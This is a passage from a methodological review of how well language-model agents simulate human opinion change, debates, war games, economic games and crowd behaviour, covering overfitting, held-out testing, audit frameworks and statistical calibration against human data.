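Agents drifted towards the accurate answer whatever their persona, which makes them poor stand-ins for people who reject the scientific consensus. But they rejected false claims much more firmly than they accepted true ones, so accuracy was not the only influence. Half the difference between the final averages for true and false claims is about 0.9 points, a rough estimate of the pull towards accuracy. The midpoint of the two averages, about −0.4, suggests a general reluctance to agree. The prompts may have encouraged this reluctance by attributing every claim to an unnamed "Theory XYZ".

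The researchers also told some agents to dismiss anything that contradicted their beliefs, and found that opinions stayed divided, as older agent-based models predict. With true claims, the spread of opinions ended at 1.52, almost the same as at the start. The agents may just have followed the instruction not to change their minds, in which case the result is little evidence of how division arises among people.

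In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) staged debates on subjects that divide Americans, including gun violence and illegal immigration. The debaters were a Republican agent, a Democratic agent and a default agent described only as American. After every round, each agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10, and these ratings were not added to the conversation. The partisans moved towards the default agent's position, even in debates without that agent. Republican agents also became more moderate when paired with each other, whereas research on echo chambers suggests that like-minded people tend to become more extreme.

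The best evidence that the model caused the drift came from retraining it. The researchers had an agent with a chosen political outlook answer 100 questions 20 times each, then trained the model on the 2,000 answers. Agents running on the retrained model kept their personas but drifted towards its new leaning. Neither study compared the agents with people who had held the same discussions, so the results don't show how much drift would have been realistic.

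### Newer models and real discussion groups

*DEBATE* makes that comparison with data from 2,788 people in 697 groups of four. Each person privately rated a statement, chatted with the other three members one at a time for four minutes each, and then privately rated the statement again. Before each chat, both partners wrote a short public post. Each agent received one person's demographic details, initial opinion and first post.

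The next table gives the change in the standard deviation of opinions within a group. A more negative number means that opinions moved closer together.

| | People | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test set, public posts | −0.085 | −0.179 | −0.326 | −0.348 |
| First test set, private ratings | −0.096 | −0.345 | −0.579 | −0.476 |
| Second test set, public posts | −0.113 | −0.101 | −0.458 | −0.556 |
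| Second test set, private ratings | −0.081 | −0.468 | −0.673 | −0.624 |

The agents converged too much in every case except Llama's public posts in the second test set. Further training on human discussions reduced the excess. A baseline in which nobody changes their mind would score zero throughout. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, that would be closer to the human figure than the models were without the further training. People barely converged in these short discussions, so a simulation has to be very accurate to beat that baseline.

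An average can be accurate even when the errors for individual groups are large. In the first test set, Llama's average change in public posts differed from the human average by only 0.09, but its typical error for a single group was 0.78. Chuang and colleagues also fitted a DeGroot model, a simple equation in which a person's opinion moves part of the way towards a partner's. The fitted weights were about 0.86 for one's own opinion and 0.14 for the partner's, so a person at 1 who met a partner at 5 would move to about 1.6. This equation did well on the error for individual groups, but its average public change of −0.37 was further from the human figure than Llama's. Either method would look better than it was if only its stronger measure were reported.

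The researchers found that agents shifted their opinions towards their partners' more than people did, and suggest this as a cause of the convergence. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) suggests a different cause. It tested which parts of classical opinion models best predict how language models' opinions change, and a bias term that depends on the model and the topic improved predictions the most. Llama 3.1 was influenced almost entirely by this bias, while Qwen3 was the most responsive to its neighbours. The drift seen in GPT-3.5 has therefore not disappeared in later models.

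The two accounts of Llama 3.1 may be compatible, because a shared bias can look like social influence. Suppose every agent moves halfway towards 4, whatever its partner says. An agent that starts at 6 will move to 5. Its partner probably started below 6, so the agent will seem to have moved towards the partner. A control without conversation can separate the two explanations. If agents drift just as far when they repeatedly state their opinions without a partner, their partners did not cause the change.

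All three models in the table are small, and the discussions lasted less than half an hour. Researchers using a stronger model or simulating months of debate would need to repeat the comparison.

### Experts and models in a war game

Simulations of crises are even harder to validate, because few real cases exist and the records of what leaders said to each other are often secret. Researchers can instead compare models with experts playing the same war game, though the experts may not act as leaders would in a real crisis.

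*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared teams of national-security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional confrontation between the United States and China. The expert teams made two moves, with 21 possible actions in total. The simulated teams agreed with the experts on about half of those actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model.

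Having the model write out a discussion among the players before the team chose its actions, rather than name the actions directly, also changed how aggressive the simulated teams were and how many actions they took. The written discussions contained little real interaction between the players, and the simulations could not account for the players' backgrounds and personal preferences. A study of how advisers persuade a hawkish leader would depend on both the interaction and these personal differences.

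Agreement on individual actions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a simulation can match how often experts take each action without combining actions as they do. Suppose half the expert teams both open talks and hold their fire, and the other half do neither. If half the simulated teams only open talks and the other half only hold their fire, the frequency of each action will match, although no simulated team behaved like any expert team. Researchers should therefore compare combinations of actions and how the second move depends on the first. They should also report the performance of a baseline that ignores the scenario and picks each action as often as experts did in other games.

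### The argument that agents are too human to model

Even a perfectly realistic agent might be a poor scientific model, according to Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*. A model is useful because it leaves things out, and their example is the Bass model of how a new product spreads. The share of the population that adopts the product in each period is

f = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

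where F is the share that has already adopted it, p is the influence of advertising and q is the influence of other people. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.15, 1% of the population adopts at the start and 4.25% does so in the period when half already have it. Doubling q raises the second figure to 8%, so anyone can see what social influence contributes.

Zeng and colleagues then imagine rebuilding the Bass model with 100 language-model agents, including an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony. One step of the model often represents a year, so a conversation lasting minutes has to stand for a year of changing opinions. The researcher has to keep the agents on the subject, because they may otherwise talk about the weather. Requiring agents to adopt after seeing six advertisements would make their decisions clear but their conversations pointless. Stony must stay recognizably cautious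 yet change believably over decades. The simulation has no equivalent of q to adjust, and the researcher has to search thousands of pages of dialogue to explain the resulting curve.

By this stage, the agents are too constrained to behave naturally and too complicated to be useful as explanations. Zeng and colleagues call this an "uncanny valley", a term usually used for robots that look almost human.

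Some of the difficulties in this thought experiment are specific to the example. The mismatch in time disappears when the subject is a short conversation, as in *DEBATE*. Researchers can also recover something like q by fitting an equation to the agents' opinions, as *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* does. But if a short equation describes the agents well, researchers have to explain why they needed a language model for the simulation.

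One answer is that researchers sometimes study language itself. Chuang and colleagues argued in 2023 that reducing messages to numbers discards the nuances of real conversation. A researcher who wants to know whether an apology calms an online argument better than a warning cannot use the Bass model, which represents neither. Zeng and colleagues largely accept this. They recommend language-model agents for studying how people frame arguments, for mock trials and negotiations, and for training through role play, where the wording matters and the conversation unfolds in real time. They object to using such agents to explain how simple individual behaviour produces a large-scale pattern.

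Taillandier and colleagues propose a test that could help decide which kind of study a simulation is. The researcher replaces the language-model agents with simple ones that never respond to each other and choose each action with a fixed probability, matched to how often the original agents chose it. If an equivalence test finds the same collective result, the fixed probabilities are enough to produce it without any conversation. If the result changes, the interaction mattered, but only human data can show whether people would interact in the same way.

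## Fitting agents to human data and testing them on new cases

When agents don't match human behavior, researchers can use human data to correct them. The main methods differ in what they require and what they can fix, and researchers can combine them.

| Repair | What it needs | What it can fix | What it may leave wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts based on a theory | A theory of the behaviour and results from related experiments | The average and spread of choices | Cases where the theory doesn't apply |
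| Prompts based on interviews or surveys | Up to several hours of each person's time | Differences in opinions and personality | Choices in economic games |
| Pooled models and settings | Several models, and human data to set their proportions | The spread of choices | Change over the rounds |
| Training on human choices | Many recorded decisions and a model that the researcher can retrain | Prediction of a person's next choice | Responses to new rules |
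| Explicit rules for some decisions | Knowledge of how those decisions work | Missing or impossible behaviour | Whatever the language model still decides |

### How a good fit can mislead

All these repairs risk overfitting, which means matching the data used for the repair in a way that doesn't carry over to other cases. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) illustrate this with an invented dictator game in which people give away $6 to $9 out of $20. An agent told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 will match them, and one told that it is self-interested but fair may match them equally well. If there is only $5 to divide, the first agent can't follow its instruction, but the second can still offer $1 or $2.

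Machine learning researchers usually fit a model to a random part of the data and test it on the rest. The first agent would pass that test because it matches every part of the $20 data. Researchers instead have to set aside whole games for testing, and whole populations too if the simulation is meant to apply to other people.

| Data | What the researcher does with it | What a match supports |
|---|---|---|
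| Fitting data | Chooses the prompts, weights or training | The agents can reproduce this result |
| Held-out games, same population | Checks the agents under other payoffs or rules | The fit carries over to similar games |
| Held-out populations, same game | Checks the agents against people from another place or background | The fit carries over to other people |
| A new game with a new population | Runs one final test | The fit survives both changes together |

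If the researcher adjusts the agents after seeing a held-out result, that result becomes fitting data, so the final test has to come after all adjustments are finished. Holding out a random tenth of the participants in one experiment does not test the agents on a new population, because those participants came from the same pool as the others.

### Prompts based on a theory

Manning and Horton tried this approach on the 11–20 money request game. GPT-4o without a persona asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 runs, whereas most people asked for 17, 18 or 19. They wrote ten prompts, most of them describing someone who thinks a certain number of steps ahead, and recorded how often each prompt led to each request. They then searched for the mixture of prompts that came closest to the choices of 108 people. In that mixture, 47% of the weight was on a prompt describing someone who thinks a varying number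 of steps ahead, from one to three, and 34% was on a similar prompt with a range of zero to five.

They report the remaining error as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) is the share of people who made request x, and Q(x) is the share of agents that did. The divergence is zero for a perfect match and grows quickly when agents almost never make a request that many people make.

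Two variants of the game served as held-out tests. In the "costless" version, every request below 20 pays 17, so undercutting further costs nothing. In the "cycle" version, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11.

| KL divergence from people | Original game (fitting data) | Costless variant | Cycle variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a persona | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
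| Mixture of reasoning prompts | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Mixture of "always pick N" prompts | 0 | Worse than no persona | Worse than no persona |

The last row shows deliberate overfitting. Each of its ten prompts told the agent to pick one particular number from 11 to 20. Because these prompts cover every possible request, some mixture of them will reproduce any human result, so a perfect fit was guaranteed. The reasoning mixture also contained ten prompts, but its agents could respond when the payoffs changed. Personas of historical figures did badly even on the fitting data, with a divergence of 2.16 after the search put 89% of the weight on Julius Caesar.

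The researchers then invented four games with requests from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7 and recorded the agents' choices before 955 people played. The reasoning mixture's error was 53 to 73% lower than GPT-4o's without a persona. In two of the games, the mixture also predicted the new players' choices better than the original players' choices did. The original players were college students and the new players came from an online panel, so the test changed the population as well as the game.

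For their largest test, Manning and Horton defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of requests, the size of the bonus, the rule for winning it and other features. They drew 1,500 at random and collected choices from 4,249 people in 1,490 of them, about three per game. Random sampling lets them estimate average accuracy for the whole family, though not for any single game.

On average, the mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o without a persona did. The ratio was 1.48 against the cognitive hierarchy model, a standard theory of limited reasoning, and 1.38 against a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. It was only 1.22 against giving every option an equal chance. Dividing the ratios shows that equal chances gave people's choices 13 to 26% more probability than the other three baselines did.

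This is because the measure heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The researchers blended each prediction with 20% random choice, except for the cognitive hierarchy model, which already includes some randomness. With ten options, if an equilibrium predicts a single choice, that choice gets a probability of 82% and each of the others gets 2%. Such a prediction has to be right more than 43% of the time to score better than giving every option 10%. Some of the mixture's advantage over the confident predictions may therefore come just from spreading probability over more options.

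Spread is only part of the explanation, because 24% of people picked the option that the agents favoured most, whereas random picks would have matched about 9%. The comparison with the cognitive hierarchy model is uneven, because the agents had been fitted to a closely related game while that model used a value from the earlier literature. Everyone played only once, so the experiment could not test learning or retaliation. The result is still the strongest evidence here that fitted agents can predict behaviour in new games, because the researchers fixed the agents months before the games existed.

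### Agents built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues simulated particular people, rather than the types of people a theory describes, in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). They had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The participants also answered surveys and played five economic games for money. In a 2026 revision, the researchers ran the agents on Claude Opus 5.5 and added a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, trained on other participants' interviews and answers.

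| | Survey answers matched | Average error in games (scale 0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the most common answer, or the average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Agent given demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Agent given the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Agent given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Qwen trained on other participants | 75.2% | 0.24 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

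On survey questions, giving agents both the interview and the surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of agents given only demographics and people's consistency with their own answers. It also raised the standard deviation of the agents' answers from 70% to 87% of the human figure. The full two-hour interview may be unnecessary, since agents given a random fifth of the transcript still matched 67.1% of answers. When accuracy is divided by people's own consistency, as Park's group did in the first version, the best prompted agent scores 92%, but always guessing the most common answer scores 75% without any knowledge of the individual.

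In the games, no amount of information about a person helped. The agents' choices were closer than people's to the ones that earned the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal what people value without showing how they act when following those values means giving something up. They propose also asking people to make small hypothetical divisions of money.

The trained Qwen model gave nearly everyone the same answer in the games, so its error of 0.24 is weak evidence of progress. On this measure, predicting the same choice for everyone can give a lower error than predicting the average. Suppose 70% of people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, scored as 1, and the rest defect, scored as 0. Predicting 0.7 for everyone gives an average error of 0.42, while predicting 1 gives 0.30, though neither prediction distinguishes between individuals. Training also changed the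 agents from too self-interested to too generous.

The Qwen test held out people but not questions, so it cannot show how the trained model would answer new questions. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

### Pooling models and settings

Teo pooled Qwen2.5 agents with different settings, which requires no interviews, and raised their relative dispersion from 0.109 to 0.179, apparently in the beauty contest. The relative dispersion among people was 0.200, so pooling closed 77% of the gap.

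A pool of agents can match the spread of human choices even if the agents' individual choices are unrealistic. Teo's 3B model guessed about 0.9 at one level of numerical precision and 44.5 at the other. An equal mixture of the two would have a standard deviation of about 22 points but contain only two different guesses. Researchers can also overfit the proportions in a pool. Some of Bin Tareaf's models never cooperated and others always did, so a researcher could weight them to produce any cooperation rate. The same caution applies to the random players who widened the spread in the network experiment.

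In Teo's public goods games, no combination of settings made contributions fall as steeply as people's did. Pooling the combinations can't fix this if each group of four uses only one, because the pooled trend is then a weighted average of the separate trends and can't be steeper than the steepest of them. Mixing different agents within a group might do better, because they would react to each other, but Teo's pooled result does not test this.

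### Training on human choices

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) is the largest attempt to train a model on human decisions. The researchers converted 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people, into text. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, leaving the original parameters unchanged and adding new ones equal to 0.15% of the total.

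The study reports the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each actual choice. Converted back into typical probabilities, where higher is better, the results are:

| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants only | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| The story around a familiar task | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
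| A third option in a task that had two | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 0.19 | 0.15 | None available |

Centaur improved on Llama in every row, but it may not have beaten chance in the last one. The items in that row came from the Law School Admission Test, whose questions normally have five options. If these also did, assigning equal probability to every option would give each one 0.20, slightly better than Centaur's result.

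These figures also come from an easier task than simulation. Centaur was given everything a person had done so far and predicted only the next choice. People tend to repeat themselves, and a program can exploit that without understanding the task. If people repeated their last choice 85% of the time in a two-option task, a program using only this fact would score 0.66. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises this kind of concern. In four experiments that Centaur predicts especially well, it still generally beat the specialised models when the prompt left out crucial information about the task. If a model can predict behaviour without the rules, its predictions may not change when a researcher changes them.

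Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without cognition and would probably fit any data with regular patterns, including data that no human produced. Binz and colleagues had partly anticipated this with a test in which Centaur predicted people's strategies with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%. That result shows that the trained model had learned something specific to people, but it does not rule out that the same method might have learned the artificial agent's strategies if trained on them instead.

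For simulation, it matters more whether Centaur can generate behaviour from start to finish. Musslick (2025) describes a reliable participant simulator as one that can produce human-like behaviour across cognitive tasks. Binz and colleagues fed Centaur's own choices back to it in a two-step task, in which players can either plan ahead or repeat whatever was just rewarded. The simulated players included planners, repeaters and mixtures of both, as human players do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that this reproduces the human pattern of mistakes, but points out that Centaur has no explicit planning mechanism. The successful runs make Centaur a reasonable candidate for similar tasks. A researcher who plans to change the rules would still need to test whether Centaur's choices respond when the instructions are withheld and then when the rewards are altered.

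### Bad settings or the wrong structure

In a hybrid, the researcher leaves some decisions to the language model and writes explicit rules for the others. Taillandier and colleagues favour hybrids for research into causes because researchers can inspect the rules, but they warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulated environment makes agents seem credible even though nobody has tested their decisions. A hybrid also has more parts to adjust, which makes it harder to tell whether a poor match calls for better settings or a different design.

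Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, offer a way to tell. The researcher first decides what counts as a setting, such as walking speed, and what belongs to the structure, such as the actions available to an agent. Independent evidence fixes a plausible range for each setting. The researcher then runs many combinations and keeps those that no other combination equals or beats on every measure while beating them on at least one. These form the frontier, the best that this structure has achieved. Three signs suggest that more tuning won't help:

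- The best results push a setting against the edge of its plausible range.
- The error hardly changes whatever the settings.
- The agents have no action that would produce the missing behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on a university graduation ceremony where about 12,300 people left a stadium. They filmed the event in 2025 and 2026, compared simulated crowds with both recordings, and used the worse of the two results each time. They compared the number of people in one area over time, people's positions, and their walking directions (scored 0 for a perfect match, 1 for a right angle, and 2 for the opposite way).

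The first version used rules alone. Each agent waited in its seat and then walked to the nearest exit. The error in direction stayed between 1.15 and 1.47 across 512 combinations of settings, which is the second sign. The area also emptied too fast, with occupancy falling to half its peak in 7.8 minutes instead of more than 11. The best combinations compensated for this with waiting times close to the limit of about three minutes, which is the first sign.

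In the second version, a language model, GPT-6 Luna, chose where each agent went and let families agree on an exit, while rules still governed walking. The third version also let agents gather somewhere with their families and linger, which people did in the recordings but the earlier agents could not do. The table gives the median change in error over 16 matched combinations, where negative numbers are improvements.

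| Change in structure | People in the area | Position | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From rules to chosen destinations | +81 | +0.91 m | −0.31 |
| Adding the option to gather | −276 | −1.18 m | +0.19 |
| Both changes together | −223 | −0.45 m | −0.13 |

The language model made two of the three measures worse at first because it exposed a compensating error. Under the rules, crowds jammed at the nearest exits, which kept people in the area for the wrong reason. Once agents spread out among the exits, the jams eased and it became obvious that a behaviour was missing. A researcher looking only at those two measures might have dropped the model.

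The same signs apply to economic games. The decline was missing from Teo's games under every setting tested, which suggests that the problem lies in the agents' structure. But Teo varied neither the agents' memory nor their personas, so the finding covers only the structures that those settings allowed. The structure is more clearly at fault when an agent sees only the last round, because changing the temperature can't lengthen its memory.

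In the stadium study, Zhao and colleagues never gave the rule-based agents the option to gather, so simple rules for lingering might have improved the fit as much as the language model did. They also chose the gathering places partly from the recordings they used to score the result. They ran each language-model combination only once. They plan to test the final version on the 2027 ceremony, which will be its first held-out event.

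## Deciding what a simulation result can support

Few simulations pass every check, but a result can still be useful if it is accurate enough for its purpose. This standard is called operational validity. It comes from older work on simulation, and Larooij and Törnberg apply it to language-model agents. A researcher therefore has to decide what a result is for before judging whether it is accurate enough.

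### Four uses and the checks they need

Suppose a researcher simulates public goods groups whose members can pay to punish each other. The result could serve four purposes:

| Use | Example | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | Punishment may backfire if members punish the most generous | The result appears with more than one prompt, random seed and model |
| Predicting an outcome | Contributions in new groups will rise by 5 tokens | The simulation predicts human results that played no part in building it, and beats a simple baseline |
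| Explaining a mechanism | Contributions rise because free riders fear punishment | The result is stable, agents' decision rules match people's, and changes to the game rule out other explanations |
| Advising on a policy | A housing association should let members fine each other | The simulation predicts the effects of similar policies on similar people, its explanation holds when the rules change, and a small trial with people agrees |

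Ye and colleagues distinguish exploratory claims, claims about mechanisms and claims about policy, and recommend stronger robustness tests at each step. They also recommend stronger tests when the stakes are high or when agents interact freely instead of playing a game with fixed payoffs. Predictions need a separate category because a forecast can be accurate even if nobody can explain why.

A simulation result used only as a hypothesis needs the fewest checks because researchers will test it later. Hullman and colleagues call this approach "simulate-then-validate". It saves effort only if the simulation helps researchers separate promising ideas from poor ones. If a model produces significant effects about as often when human studies find no effect as when they find one, it is useless for choosing which experiments to run. Cui and colleagues' results suggest that some models may come close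 to this.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) presents its simulation results only as hypotheses. The researchers simulated a market in which AI developers compete for high scores on public tests, with language models playing the developers, funders and regulator. Keeping the test questions and their weighting secret brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most tests, but further from it on a few. The researchers chose users' needs and the scoring formula by hand, and they acknowledge that these choices partly define the result. Other researchers can look for the same effect in the real market, but the simulation doesn't estimate how large it would be there.

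The main danger in evaluating a simulation's predictions is testing them on events that have already happened. Wu and colleagues point out that the model's training data may include accounts of those events, and that the model may still recognise them after names and dates are removed from the prompt. They also recommend claiming only broad patterns in group behaviour, not exact figures, when agents vary less than people do.

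A policymaker relying on one of the four SILICA models in which punishment lowered contributions would have advised against allowing punishment, even though it raises contributions in human groups. Bin Tareaf considers such simulations suitable for forming hypotheses about how an interaction begins, but not for predicting how it develops or what effect an institution will have.

### The SILICA ladder

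Bin Tareaf grades each finding on a three-tier ladder, and a finding must meet all the requirements of the lower tiers to reach a higher one.

| Tier | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1: exploratory | The finding appears in the standard version of the game in at least one model |
| 2: robust | It keeps its direction in at least 80% of the reworded and redesigned versions, in at least three model families, and does not reverse when the payoffs change to favour the opposite |
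| 3: transferable | It passes an equivalence test against the human benchmark, and the transcripts fit the mechanism found in human experiments |

Convention formation is the only finding that reaches the second tier. Ten of the twelve models formed a convention in the standard naming game, and seven of those met the 80% requirement: all four Qwen3 models, both Qwen2.5 models and Gemma-2. These seven span three families only because Bin Tareaf counts Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 separately. The two are successive generations from one laboratory, and counting them as one family would move the finding back to the first tier.

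The finding also met the payoff requirement, although agents that simply ignore payoffs would meet it too.

Convention formation does not reach the third tier because the mechanism seems to differ from the human one. With shuffled lists of names, the models that reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times faster than agents in the classic naming game. This is an indirect comparison with humans, since the classic game is a computer model and not a record of people negotiating. The ladder also has no threshold for how much faster agents must be for their mechanism to count as different.

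The decline in public goods contributions stays in the first tier. Only Qwen3-32B showed it in the standard game. In that model, the decline persisted under every representation change but appeared in only half of the design versions. Outside the Qwen3 family, it appeared only in Qwen2.5, in about a sixth of one model's design versions. Qwen3-32B's contributions were also too low to match people's in either the first or the last round.

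The first tier is a very low bar, because a finding can enter it even when ten of eleven models contradict it. Reporting how many models support a finding alongside its tier would keep readers from overestimating that support. Because Bin Tareaf left the ladder out of the deposited analysis plan, readers cannot rule out that the results influenced the ladder's thresholds.

### The Social Simulation Audit Card

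Ye and colleagues' Audit Card is a procedure for checking whether a particular claim is robust. The researcher states the claim, lists the changes to test and decides which of them are relevant to it. A relevant change alters a meaningful social condition, such as who knows whom, while an irrelevant one alters only how the researcher built the simulation. Before seeing any results, the researcher also decides what would count as the claim surviving. The last two steps are to report the size of each effect and choose a verdict:

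- **Robust:** the claim survives the changes tested.
- **Scope-limited:** it holds only under some relevant conditions.
- **Implementation-sensitive:** it depends on a choice that should not matter.
- **Inconclusive:** the tests do not settle the question.

Ye and colleagues apply the Card to their own prisoner's dilemma and judge the claim of stable cooperation to be implementation-sensitive, because changing the persona's format alone made GPT-5.2's cooperation collapse.

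One research team judges its claim that a simulated social network forms an echo chamber to be scope-limited. The team ran the simulation on three starting networks, which differed in how often connected users shared an opinion. In the least divided network, 46% of interactions stayed within an opinion group, compared with 54% in each of the other two. The team uses 50% as the threshold for an echo chamber, so only the two networks at 54% qualify.

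This conclusion depends on the threshold chosen. Stance assortativity, which compares interactions with random mixing, was 0.142 even in the least divided network. If both measures use the same groups, only about 37% of interactions would have been within a group under random mixing. Compared with random mixing, all three networks were echo chambers to some degree.

The researcher's view of what is relevant can also change the verdict. Suppose a moral description of the game raises cooperation. The claim is scope-limited if the researcher counts the description as relevant, as Ye and colleagues do, and implementation-sensitive otherwise. The researcher has to decide this before seeing the results, because someone who decided afterward could rescue a fragile claim by narrowing it. Ye and colleagues recommend deciding first but do not present their own two cases as preregistered audits.

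The Card's largest omission is human data, and Ye and colleagues say that human fidelity needs separate validation. The Card also has no test for memorised results. SILICA's ladder covers both, but it applies the same requirements to every finding regardless of intended use, and it has no grade for a finding that holds only under certain social conditions.

Neither scheme requires a simulation to predict a new case, so a good grade on either is not enough to support a prediction. A researcher could use the Card to define the claim, run the ladder's comparisons with human data and altered payoffs, and add a test on held-out cases.

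### The case for replacing participants

The most ambitious use of a simulation is substitution, where its results replace data from people. The best evidence for substitution comes from predictions of experimental effects. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 preregistered survey experiments, and Hullman and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.85 between the predicted and actual effects. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), the tests included unpublished studies, and GPT-4 was in many cases more reliable than human experts.

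GPT-4 also overestimated the size of the effects, an error that a correlation does not measure. If three treatments change people's answers by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. A researcher could use those predictions to choose the best treatment but would expect twice its actual benefit.

Predictions are less consistently accurate for experiments in everyday settings. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested predictions for 276 field experiments from economics. The predictions were correct 78% of the time, but experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were much harder to predict. The average is therefore a poor guide to how accurate predictions would be in a study of discrimination.

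Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, make the broader case for simulation. They identify five obstacles: too little diversity, bias, a tendency to please the user, poor generalisation to new situations, and "alienness", meaning accurate results produced by processes unlike those in people. They expect progress on all five, partly because most studies have tried only a few of the available ways to improve accuracy. For now, they recommend simulations for exploratory research and developing theories.

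*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* (2026) accepts that GPT-4 predicts many effects well, including some from after its training data ended, but objects that accurate prediction does not identify the process that produced the data. Without a strategy for identifying that process, it argues, simulations can supply hypotheses and forecasts but cannot replace evidence from people.

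### Two mechanisms with the same outcome

Data identify a mechanism when they rule out the other mechanisms that could have produced the same result. Suppose contributions in a public goods game start at 10 tokens and fall by 20% every round. Two kinds of players could produce this decline. Responders give 80% of what the others gave in the previous round. Schedule followers ignore the others and give 10 tokens, then 8, then 6.4 and so on, perhaps because they have read that contributions decline this way.

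Now suppose a new rule forces everyone to give 10 tokens in the third round only.

| Contribution in round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind, without the rule | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Responders, with the rule | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Schedule followers, with the rule | 10 | 8 | 10 | 5.1 | 4.1 |

Without the rule, responders and schedule followers cannot be distinguished by any amount of contribution data. With it, responders keep giving more after the third round, while schedule followers immediately return to their old schedule. If people are responders and the agents are schedule followers, the simulation will match every past game perfectly but miss the rule's lasting benefit.

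The position paper names three processes that can produce the same simulation result: recalling the training text, playing the role described in the prompt, and responding to other agents. The schedule followers are an example of recall. Agents given a persona that becomes less generous over time would be role-playing, and they could produce the same figures.

This problem occurred in SILICA's naming game, where the shared order of the names hid the agents' negotiation. Bin Tareaf concludes that a benchmark can support a claim about a mechanism only if the researcher varies every feature of the set-up that could produce the same outcome without that mechanism.

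In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for testing mechanisms inside a simulation. They add a sentence describing a behaviour to every agent's profile and compare the outcome with a matched simulation without it. Then they read the record of agents' actions to see whether the change happened the way the theory predicts. Across four simulated settings, 12 of the 23 added behaviours had a clear effect in the predicted direction.

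Sometimes the outcome changed, but the record was inconsistent with the explanation. One setting concerned cascades, in which one person's generosity makes others more generous. Some rules changed contributions in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners did, so spreading generosity could not have caused those changes. Different ways of saying that an agent dislikes inequality could also move the outcome in opposite directions.

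This method shows how a rule affects agents, but not whether people follow that rule. An agent told to dislike inequality may just be playing its role. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using such simulations to narrow down explanations before testing them on people.

### How far prediction can go

The two sides agree that simulations are useful for exploration but disagree about how much accurate prediction can prove. Hewitt and colleagues' result is stronger evidence than a match with past averages because the model predicted how people responded to interventions. A model that predicts the effects of many different interventions leaves fewer rival explanations. But these were survey experiments, in which people do not react to each other over many rounds, so the result provides little evidence about groups. It justifies using a model to forecast similar experiments, but not to replace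 participants in a repeated game.

Small errors can also distort comparisons between groups. *Validating language models as study participants* warns that a model's errors may be related to the characteristics under study. If agents give 1 token too many when playing rich people and 1 too few when playing poor people, their average error may be zero, but the estimated difference between rich and poor will be wrong by 2 tokens.

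Hullman and colleagues favour statistical calibration, which uses simulated participants alongside real ones. In its simplest form, the researcher collects simulated choices for a large sample, then uses a smaller group of people to correct them:

estimate = average simulated choice + average of (human choice − simulated choice)

Suppose 1,000 simulated people give an average of 12 tokens. For another 100 people, the researcher has both real and simulated choices. The real choices average 8 tokens and the simulated ones average 11. The corrected estimate is 12 + (8 − 11) = 9 tokens.

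The correction removes the average bias if the 100 people are representative of the population, but it makes the estimate more precise only if the model predicts well enough who gives more. Suppose human choices have a standard deviation of 6 tokens and simulated ones 5. With the 100 people alone, the standard error is 0.60. If real and simulated choices have a correlation of 0.75, the correction reduces the standard error to 0.43, about the same as surveying 195 people without the simulation. If the correlation is only 0.2, the standard error rises to 0.72, so the researcher would do better to ignore the simulation or give it less weight.

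The gains may therefore be small in economic games, where Park and colleagues' interviews did not help agents predict individual choices. The method also assumes independent observations, but players in a repeated game influence each other, so the researcher would have to calibrate whole groups and recruit many more people.

Some objections to replacing human participants with models would remain even if simulations were accurate. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites Agnew and colleagues, who argue that replacing participants conflicts with including people in research about them and with understanding their experience. A model also retains the attitudes of the period its training text comes from, so its answers may become outdated as views change.

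### What researchers have checked so far

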